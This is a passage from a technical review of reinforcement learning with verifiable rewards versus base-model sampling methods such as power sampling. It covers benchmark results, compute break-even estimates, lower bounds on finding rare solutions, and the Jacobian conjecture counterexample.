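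Early stopping achieved much of the same effect with no new algorithm and a quarter of the training. BBG led early stopping by about one point at both one and 256 attempts, except on AIME 2025, where its ten-point lead in coverage comes from three of the 30 problems. BBG also saves less computation than the share of problems it drops would suggest, because the trainer has to generate rollouts for a problem before dropping it.

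### Beating the base model or only beating GRPO

MaxRL has the strongest evidence of raising coverage above the base model's, since it did so for two Qwen3 models on most of the benchmarks tested. Some of the gain may have come from better formatting, because both models had only been pretrained. But training with GRPO could also have improved their formatting, and coverage still fell, so formatting is unlikely to explain MaxRL's lead over GRPO.

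BBG mostly preserved coverage. Apart from the three extra AIME problems, its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on every benchmark. W-RF alone beat standard training but remained below the base model on the harder benchmarks. Early stopping narrowed that gap but did not close it.

UCPO and MaxPO outperformed other trained models, which is easier than matching their base models' coverage. UCPO's average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO's. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a method would have had to beat standard training by about nine points to match the base model on the harder benchmarks. The models and sampling budgets differ, so it is unclear whether UCPO kept all of its base models' coverage.

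The model trained with the pass@8 objective beat its starting model, but the test allowed only eight attempts. The evidence for replay also comes from pass@8, and the evidence for inverse probability scaling comes from counts of distinct answers. Neither measure shows how these methods affect the share of problems solved in hundreds of attempts.

BBG gives its largest weight to groups in which every attempt failed. MaxRL ignores those groups and still increased coverage, so learning from them isn't necessary to prevent the usual loss of coverage. Both methods put less weight than GRPO on problems that the model already solves reliably, which fits the view that continued training on those problems causes much of that loss.

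## How much of the gain from training can sampling from the base model recover, and at what cost?

On easier benchmarks, changing how answers are sampled from the base model can recover most of the single-attempt gain from RLVR. On harder ones it has recovered much less, and each answer takes several times as much compute. The approach is based on the view that RLVR mainly sharpens the base model's output distribution. If that is all training does, a sampler could find the answers to which the model already assigns high probability without changing the weights. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed the best-known method of this kind, power sampling, which needs neither training data nor a verifier.

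### Sharpening whole answers

Power sampling draws each complete answer y with a probability proportional to

π_base(y)^α,

where α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but separately for each token. At a temperature of 1/4, the model raises every next-token probability to the fourth power, rescales them to sum to one, and draws a token before considering the next position. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model adding 2 and 2. The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing the other 60%. It answers 4 with 95% probability after planning and 55% after guessing, and otherwise answers 5.

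| Complete answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, then 5 | 2% | ~0% | ~0% |
| Guess 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Total correct | 71% | 74% | 86% |

Low temperature makes the model guess 84% of the time, because guessing is the more probable first step. Power sampling makes it plan more often than guess. This is because planning nearly always leads to the same answer, which makes that complete response the most probable of the four.

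Power sampling favors solutions to which the model assigns high probability, and these can be wrong. Suppose a model writes a correct solution in four different ways, each with 15% probability, and one wrong solution with 40% probability. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time, but power sampling with α = 4 is right only 7% of the time. With enough ordinary samples, a majority vote over final answers would almost always be right.

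Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of tokens (192 in the original experiments).
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
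3. The sampler replaces the old text with the new one with probability min(1, [π_base(new)/π_base(old)]^α × q(old)/q(new)). Otherwise it keeps the old text.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends.

Here q is the probability of producing one text by rewriting the other from the chosen position. It corrects for the model's tendency to propose probable text when it rewrites. If the model rewrites at a temperature of 1, this correction reduces the exponent on the probability ratio from α to α − 1. With α = 4, the sampler then always accepts a rewrite that is more probable than the old text, and accepts one that is half as probable one time in eight. Karan and Du used a temperature of 1/4 for the rewrites, which changes q but not the target distribution. With enough attempts, the results follow the power distribution, but the number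 of attempts needed can be enormous for long texts.

### The original results

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained by GRPO on MATH problems, allowing answers of up to 3,072 tokens. The table gives single-attempt accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
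| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from GRPO for both Qwen models. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, recovered 67% for one model and 54% for the other. Power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with the Phi model mostly reflects a poor training run, since GRPO made that model worse at programming and barely better at mathematics.

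Power sampling also preserved more diversity than GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, its pass@k was above GRPO's at every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k shown. Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 MATH-500 problems. With their own faster version of power sampling, 62.5% of the answers were duplicates, compared with 83.3% with GRPO. The two methods had similar accuracy, so a difference in accuracy does not explain the gap.

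Each power sample counts as a single attempt in these comparisons, although it takes much more compute than an ordinary sample. For answers of T tokens, written in blocks of B tokens with N rewrites per block, the sampler generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiple is 8.84 with N = 10, B = 192 and the average MATH-500 answer length of 679 tokens. At a fixed block size, it grows in proportion to answer length, because each rewrite replaces half of the text on average.

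### Is the power distribution the right target?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that practical samplers never reach the power distribution, and that reaching it would not reliably help. When they ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps at high α, it accepted almost only more probable rewrites and soon got stuck. They also tested sequential Monte Carlo, a faster sampler that grows many candidate answers in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. By the end, its 64 candidates shared only six distinct beginnings.

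Both samplers thus behave like a search for probable text, and a simpler search does about as well. Talwar and colleagues had the model write 16 answers in parallel. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four most probable partial answers and duplicated them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, this method scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for sequential Monte Carlo and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

To test the power distribution itself, they trained models to match it, using the penalty for leaving the base model described earlier. If the reward r(y) is the base model's own log-probability of the answer, the optimum π_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) becomes π_base(y)^(1 + 1/β), so β = 1/3 gives α = 4. The results depended on the model:

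- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH-500, the best of all the methods, and 41.0% on GPQA, 4.5 points above the next best.
- Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached 43.6% on MATH-500, three points below sequential Monte Carlo.
- Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, collapsed to very short answers.

The collapse follows from the definition of the target. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the most probable answers tend to be short. The samplers avoid this because they don't get close enough to the target. An instruction-tuned model has learned how long an answer should be, which may be why the Instruct version did not collapse.

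Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, offer some evidence on the other side. Their sampler rewrites from positions where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, since a random position usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.4% to 71.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. They also compared their sampler with best-of-N at the same token budget, where best-of-N chose the complete answer with the highest average log-probability. The sampler won all six comparisons with best-of-N at ordinary temperature and five at low temperature.

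The two sets of results are compatible. The simple method that came closest in Talwar and colleagues' MATH-500 test on the pretrained model also selects among partial answers, while Zhou and colleagues compared their sampler with selection among finished answers. Intervening before an answer is complete may matter more than matching a particular distribution.

### Harder problems and the trained model's tokens

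Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained three pretrained models with GRPO and compared them with several ways of sampling from the base models, all with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table gives single-attempt accuracy. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | GRPO |
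|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

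Power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training on MATH-500. This is far below Karan and Du's figure, partly because their baseline used a temperature of 1, so their gain included the benefit of a lower temperature. Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

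Zhou and colleagues did find gains on AIME 2026, with answers of up to 6,144 tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 6.4% at low temperature, 9.5% with Karan and Du's sampler and 10.3% with Zhou and colleagues' sampler. Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% for the same base model on earlier AIME sets, so the benchmark year, the prompt or other settings must explain the large difference. Power sampling may help most when ordinary sampling falls unusually far short of what a model can do.

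Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the base model's tokens with the trained model's. Both models processed the same text at every position, and the program sampled the next token from the base model unless the two models' most probable tokens differed, in which case it inserted the trained model's. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised the 4B model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so the insertions recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, they recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for the three models.

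A few inserted tokens can change the rest of an answer. With the insertions, answers averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model and 6,504 for the trained one. Every answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing only that first word raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. This recovered 35% of the gain from training without extra computation per token, but it required knowing which word to use.

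The later insertions added another 5.2 points, and simple rules could not replace them. Inserting "Wait" at positions like those where the trained model uses it lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Inserting the base model's own top choice where the two models disagreed gave an accuracy of only 14.7%. The base model can write 96% of a good answer, but without the trained model it does not reliably get the remaining choices right.

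Inserting tokens also gave higher coverage than either model alone.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model with inserted tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, combining the two models within each answer leads the trained model by 6.1 points, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It leads the base model by 5.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Picking one model at random to write each answer, with the trained model picked 92% of the time, scored only 61.5%. The advantage therefore comes from combining the models within an answer.

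This comparison gives each method the same number of attempts but not the same compute. With insertions, both models run at every token, and the answers are nearly twice as long as the base model's. By token counts, 256 attempts with insertions use about as much compute as 490 attempts by the trained model or 980 by the base model. The base model's coverage was still rising by nine points with each doubling of attempts, so it would probably catch up at equal compute.

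Answer length also affects the usual comparison between base and trained models. Here the trained model's answers were twice as long, so 64 of them used about as many tokens as 128 from the base model. At those budgets coverage was almost equal, at 51.9% and 52.5%. The base model therefore caught up at about 128 attempts when the two were matched by tokens, instead of 256 when they were matched by number of attempts.

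### Training a model to imitate the sampler

A developer can avoid running power sampling on every query by training a model to imitate its results. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, collect answers from a power sampler and fine-tune the base model on them. They report that the fine-tuned model can match or beat power sampling with much less computation per query. They also prove that the exact power distribution improves accuracy only if correctness and the base model's log-probability are positively correlated under that distribution. Imitation therefore cannot help on problems where the model is confidently wrong.

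In *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained generates 16 candidate answers to each question itself, in blocks of 64 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model scores every block. The scores determine which partial answers to drop or duplicate and how much weight each finished answer gets in training. Training used 9,600 answers to GSM8K questions and no answer key.

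The table gives accuracy on 250 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 1/4.

| Model | One answer | Sampler with 16 candidates | At least one of the 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| After training | 78.4% | 80.0% | 81.6% |

Using 16 candidates had added 12.4 points, and a single answer from the trained model recovered 11.6 of them, or 94%. The exact share is uncertain because the test had only 250 problems, but two further training runs gave similar or better accuracy on a slightly different test. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about three points on both MATH-500 and GSM8K.

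Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the same number of answers, each up to 1,024 tokens. Imitation scored 3.8 points higher on MATH-500 and 5.4 points higher on AIME, but each difference was less than two standard errors. GRPO got no signal from 39% of its groups because all 16 rewards were equal. This was also a very short run for GRPO. The 4B model in Zhang and colleagues' study trained on 471,040 rollouts, about 49 times as many. The result suggests that imitation learns quickly, but it doesn't show which method is better after a full-length run.

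### When training pays for itself

Sampling methods cost more on every query, while the cost of training arises once. Suppose a training run uses 1,024,000 rollouts, for example 1,000 steps with 128 problems and eight rollouts each. Suppose also that each rollout costs as much as three ordinary generations once the weight update is included. If one answer from the trained model then replaces eight from the base model, each query saves seven generations, and the run pays for itself after

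1,024,000 × 3 / 7 ≈ 440,000 queries.

The factor of three is a compromise between counting arithmetic operations and measuring money or time. Generating a token takes about two operations per model parameter, by the standard estimate that *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) estimates a total of ten for reinforcement learning, including six for the update, so a training rollout takes as many operations as five generations. The factor is lower in money or time because generation is slow for the number of operations it needs. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) notes that generation often accounts for most of the cost of training. The same paper describes a training method that typically performs comparably to DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, with 30% of the rollouts. A saving of that size would reduce the break-even point in proportion.

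On some benchmarks, one sample from a trained model can realistically replace eight from its base model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the trained 4B model solved 84.4% of MATH-500 in one attempt, and its base model solved 81.6% at least once in eight attempts. But on AIME, four attempts by the base model were enough to match one by the trained model. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the third row.

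| Change to the example | Queries needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Each rollout costs five generations | 730,000 |
| The trained model's answers are twice as long, in training and in use | 1,020,000 |
| Answers are twice as long, and four base samples are enough | 3,070,000 |
| The user checks each base sample at half the cost of a generation | 280,000 |
| The user stops at the first correct answer, with p = 0.5 | 3,100,000 |

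Longer answers increase the compute needed for training and reduce the compute saved on each later query. If the trained model's answers were eight times as long, the savings in this example would never make up for the compute used in training.

Unit tests that take little compute favor sampling from the base model, because the user can stop as soon as a program passes, which takes two attempts on average when p is 0.5. If the verifier is a judge model that takes a lot of compute, the trained model has the advantage, because its single answer needs no selection, while the user has to run the judge on every sample from the base model.

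A majority vote can match training without a verifier. Ji and colleagues found that a vote over 16 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on 78.9% of MATH-500, compared with 78.5% for GRPO and 75.8% for their version of power sampling. The savings from drawing one sample per query instead of 16 would offset the example training run after about 205,000 queries.

Training a model to imitate a sampler makes up for its compute much sooner. *Sharpen Without Search* used three generations for each of its 9,600 training answers, or 28,800 in total. If one answer from the trained model then replaces 16 candidates, each query saves 15 generations, and the savings reach 28,800 after about 1,900 queries.

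All these figures leave out failed runs and the search for good training settings. They also matter only to whoever pays for the training, since a user who downloads a released model gets the savings from the first query. The sampling methods also differ in speed, because independent samples can run at the same time, while the rewrites in Karan and Du's power sampling must run one after another. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues measured 2.5 minutes per MATH-500 problem for power sampling and 0.22 minutes for their own sampler, which generates several short continuations to estimate how each candidate token would turn out. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also found power sampling considerably slower than the other inference methods it timed.

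### Dividing a fixed budget

Most research on dividing compute is about how to divide it within training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Pass@1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning, but for larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. The extra training therefore made those models more reliable on a single attempt but didn't help users who could already check 16 answers.

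*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of rollouts per problem increases with the total compute budget and then levels off. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 64 rollouts per problem with five. The model learned more per problem with 64, but early in training it improved more per unit of compute with five. Evaluating answers to calculate the reward can also use a noticeable share of the compute, so *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes it in the total.

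*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses the choice between training and sampling more directly, using a simplified model that allows exact calculations. In this model, compute can be spent on more training examples or on more candidate answers for a reward model to choose from. Generating more candidates is better when the reward model is accurate and the task is easy enough, and more training can be better otherwise. The setup is far simpler than a language model trained with RLVR, but the need for an accurate reward model is consistent with the earlier evidence on imperfect verifiers.

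Training and repeated sampling can also be combined. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* trains a small model to suggest concepts that a larger, unchanged model then uses when it attempts a problem. In a typical training step of 413 seconds, the large model's rollouts took about 300 seconds and the update took only 10. After training, the small model adds one short generation per problem, so the total compute is almost the same as for ordinary repeated sampling.

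## When can neither approach reach a rare correct solution?

Repeated sampling and RLVR both depend on the model sometimes producing a correct answer, so both can fail on a problem where it almost never does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in 100,000, that chance reaches 50% at about 69,000 attempts and 95% at about 300,000. The 300,000 attempts on this one problem would equal about 6% of the 5.3 million rollouts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole training run.

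Each problem gets far fewer attempts in training. If a run goes through its data 20 times and draws 16 rollouts per problem each time, each problem gets 320 rollouts. If p stays the same throughout, the chance that at least one is correct is about 0.3%.

| Success probability p | Draws for a 95% chance of a success | Chance of a success in 320 training rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 96% |
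| 0.001 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | 0.03% |

A single success may not be enough either. In a group of 16, it gets an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible for that group size, but standard GRPO discards the solution after the update. Even if that update made the solution ten times as likely, the next success would take another 10,000 rollouts on average. Storing the solution and training on it again, as d'Aliberti and colleagues do, would make better use of it.

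### Groups in which every rollout fails

In the example, nearly every group consists of 16 wrong answers. Every reward in such a group equals the group's mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward part of the GRPO update is also 0, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows. GRPO therefore gets no signal from these groups, not even to make the wrong answers less likely.

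In the version of GRPO that Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Predictable GRPO*, the update combines a reward part with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. When the reward part is zero, the penalty still pulls the model towards the reference. If the reference is the base model, this can undo a fall in p, but it also works against any rise in p that came from training on other problems.

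Dr. GRPO has the same blind spot, because it also subtracts the group's mean. MaxRL, MaxPO and UCPO learn nothing from an all-failed group either. To push down wrong answers in such a group, a method has to compare them with something other than the group's own average:

- Chen, Zheng and colleagues give each wrong answer a fixed negative reward and do not subtract the group's average.
- PPO compares the reward with a network's prediction. If the network expects 0.05 and every rollout earns 0, the advantages are negative on average. This effect fades as the network learns to expect failure.
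- A trainer can subtract the average reward of the whole batch. If that average is 0.4, every rollout in the all-failed group gets −0.4.

Lowering the probability of wrong answers raises p only slowly when p starts at 0.00001. Suppose the probability they lose is shared among the remaining answers in proportion to their current probabilities. Eliminating wrong answers that make up 90% of the total probability would then raise p only tenfold, to 0.0001. Raising it to 0.01 would require eliminating 99.9%, which is more feasible if the model keeps repeating a few mistakes than if each wrong answer is different.

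### Conditions for both approaches to fail

Both approaches will probably fail if four conditions hold together:

1. The success probability p is far below one over the number of draws the user can afford.
2. Training on other problems does not raise p enough.
3. Partial progress earns no reward.
4. Nobody supplies outside information, such as a hint or part of a solution.

The first condition is a matter of degree. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n draws is about 63% when p is 1/n, 10% when p is 1/(10n), and 1% when p is 1/(100n).

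The second condition can fail even if each update has only a tiny effect. If each of 1,000 updates on other problems raises the natural logarithm of p by 0.007, p rises about 1,100-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.011. About one in six groups of 16 attempts would then contain a success, even if the model had never solved the problem before. The ten-step example and the artificial-language study showed how practice on easier problems can have this effect. If each update instead lowered the logarithm by 0.007, p would become about 1,100 times smaller.

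Partial credit can let a model learn a rare solution one stage at a time. Suppose a solution has five stages and the model completes each one 10% of the time, so p is again 0.00001. If completing the first stage earns some reward, 81% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one that earns it. Once the model has mastered one stage, it completes the next in about a tenth of its rollouts. If only a finished solution earns a reward, the first reward takes 100,000 rollouts on average.

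The fourth condition matters because outside information changes the distribution the model samples from. A solution that has probability 0.00001 when the prompt contains only the problem statement may be common once the prompt also includes the first half of that solution.

### When wrong answers pass more often than correct ones appear

Even when the model produces a correct answer, both approaches can fail if the verifier is imperfect. In the earlier example with the same p, if the verifier accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, only about 1% of the answers it accepts are correct.

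In training, accepting wrong answers can be worse than having no signal. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the 320 rollouts is wrong but accepted, and only a 0.3% chance that at least one is correct. If a wrong answer is the only accepted rollout in its group, it gets the full advantage of +3.87. If it passed because of a lasting flaw in the verifier, such as a missing unit test, the same mistake will pass every time the model repeats it, so training can make the mistake common while the correct solution stays rare.

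### A lower bound on the number of samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that no training algorithm can find the solution with far fewer samples on every problem if it learns about the model only by sampling from it.

They define two levels of access. With weak access, the algorithm chooses a prompt and receives one response from the base model, along with d numbers, called features, that describe the response. With strong access, it can also choose any values for the trainable parameters θ and sample from the resulting model. These models have the form

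π_θ(y) ∝ π_base(y) × e^(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β),

where φ(y) is the list of features of response y, ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the sum of each feature multiplied by its parameter, and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. This form includes a language model in which only the last layer changes during training. Foster and colleagues count how many responses the algorithm samples and, separately, how many rewards it requests.

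The bound depends on the coverage coefficient, C. This is the largest value, over all responses, of

π*(y) / π_base(y),

where π* is the best model under the penalty. "Coverage" here refers to how much probability the base model gives to good responses, not to the share of problems it solves.

In the running example, suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.05, the best model is correct 99.98% of the time, and C is about 100,000, or 1/p. With β = 0.25, the stronger penalty limits even the best model to being correct 0.05% of the time, and C is about 55. In general, C is close to the smaller of 1/p and e^(1/β).

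The theorem covers algorithms that reliably get close to the best model whenever C is below a given limit. In the worst case, such an algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of

e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)) and the limit on C.

With β = 0.05, 10,000 features and a limit of 100,000, these are about 268,000, 22,000 and 100,000. The algorithm therefore needs about 22,000 samples, up to a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. The bound holds even with strong access, where the algorithm can sample from any trained version of the model.

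The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. A trained model is likely to produce that response only if θ points almost exactly in the right direction, and rewards provide no information about that direction until the response appears. The algorithm can either search through the directions, whose number grows exponentially with d, or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears.

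The bound is on the number of samples, and the number of rewards needed can be much smaller. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model and first requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from the ones already tested. It then uses the results to choose further responses. The number of samples in their guarantee grows in proportion to C, but the number of rewards does not depend on C. This would help when each check is slow or expensive, but the model would still have to generate all the samples.

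The theorem leaves several ways to find a rare solution more cheaply:

- It is a worst-case result for a problem designed to give no clues. Many real problems can offer partial credit.
- The proof uses only one prompt, so it does not rule out learning from easier problems.
- If there are few possible responses, the algorithm can try them all. On a test where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program can submit each one to the answer key, although this produces no reasoning.
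- If there are few features, the bound becomes very weak. With 1,000 features and β = 0.05, the first expression is only 3.5.
- An algorithm may be able to explore token by token. If a solution depends on five choices with a probability of 10% each, the coefficient for the whole response can be 100,000, but for each choice it is at most 10. Foster and colleagues prove that a token-level coefficient can replace C if a model of the same form that writes token by token can represent the best model.

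### The support argument

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Invisible Leash* that RLVR cannot add answers to the base model's support, which is the set of correct answers to which the model gives a probability above zero. RLVR learns from answers that the model samples, and the model never samples an answer with zero probability.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the premise of zero probability rarely holds, because a language model's softmax gives every string some probability. They therefore also define a practical version, in which an answer counts as reachable only if its probability exceeds a small threshold. Training can move answers across that threshold in either direction.

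To show how often this happens, the table compares seven trained models with the models they started from. It gives the number of problems each model solved at least once, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens.

| Trained model | Samples per problem (mathematics / other) | Both solved | Only trained | Only base | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5B) | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
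| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron (14B) | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus (14B) | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 256 / none | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR (7B, problems with images) | 8,192 / none | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses outnumber gains in all seven comparisons. For ProRL, they do so by more than four to one, which is far too uneven to be due to chance. The splits for Phi4, OLMo-2 and OVR could easily be due to chance.

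The problems that neither model solved may still be solvable. If a model has a 0.00001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 8,192 attempts will fail 92% of the time. Larger budgets also make false positives more likely. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, a problem that the model always gets wrong will still appear solved within 8,192 attempts 56% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also found large gains on some puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated tasks that was part of ProRL's training data. On graph-coloring problems with 20 vertices, the base model solved almost none in one attempt and 90.1% in 4,096, while ProRL solved 88.1% in one. On another task, boxnet, ProRL solved more problems with 1,024 samples (36.6%) than the base model did with 16,384 (34.5%). The researchers adjusted the prompts and grading so that formatting errors would not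 lower the base model's scores. The results do not show whether ProRL found correct answers to similarly hard problems during training or built up to them through easier ones.

The support argument therefore sets no absolute limit on an ordinary language model. Top-p sampling does give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, but training can change which ones. Suppose three next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%, and the cutoff is 95%. The sampler will never choose the third, because the first two already total 96%. If training on other problems changes the probabilities to 70%, 20% and 10%, the first two total only 90%, so the third becomes available even though the model has never sampled it on this problem.

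Wu and colleagues also argue that a strict limit on how far the model can move from its base keeps rare answers rare, but this depends on how strict the limit is. Raising the probability of a correct answer on one problem from 0.00001 to 0.5 requires a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 5.1 for the complete answer, which averages only 0.001 per token over 5,000 tokens. Even if the limit allows this change, training still needs a signal that favors the correct answer.

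The support argument doesn't explain the losses either, because no correct answer loses probability at the optimum of the penalized objective described earlier. Wu and colleagues also prove this in an appendix. The losses must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal, probably including small groups of rollouts and shared weights.

### Rarity depends on the model

One sampler may easily find a solution that another would almost never find. A recent example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1939. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the conjecture's refutation in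 three dimensions to July 19, 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

The counterexample is easy to check with a computer algebra program. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot have an inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated July 20, also verifies it in the proof checker Isabelle.

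In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) considers such a counterexample "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". He notes that a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients. A map needs three of these polynomials, or 360 coefficients in all. Its Jacobian determinant can have up to 1,330 terms, and every one except the constant must cancel. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try.

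For a program that picks coefficients at random, p is therefore effectively zero. For Fable 5, working with Alpöge, p was evidently high enough to succeed with the effort they spent. So the same problem can meet the conditions for both approaches to fail with one model but not with another.

Fable 5's p is unclear because a search found no public count of its attempts. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond using Fable 5. The forum user SonOfLilit writes in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* that nobody had published the model's chain of thought. The model may also have built on earlier attempts, in which case the formula for independent draws would not apply. Even with a count, a fair estimate of how often such searches succeed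 would have to include the open problems the model failed to solve.

SonOfLilit then gave one copy of Fable the counterexample and had it write a guide that explained how to find one but didn't reveal the answer. A second copy followed the guide, with more hints when it struggled, and eventually succeeded. So the model could find the answer with help, but we can't infer much from this about its chances without help.

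The two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture was still open when Monash Lens published *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. If a model failed to find a counterexample in two dimensions, that could be because counterexamples are too rare for it to find or because none exist.

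## What outside help makes hard problems trainable?

When every rollout on a problem fails, giving the model the start of a known solution can make some rollouts succeed, and GRPO can then learn from the problem. Worked solutions from a stronger model can do the same. It is less clear how much of what a model learns this way carries over to new problems.

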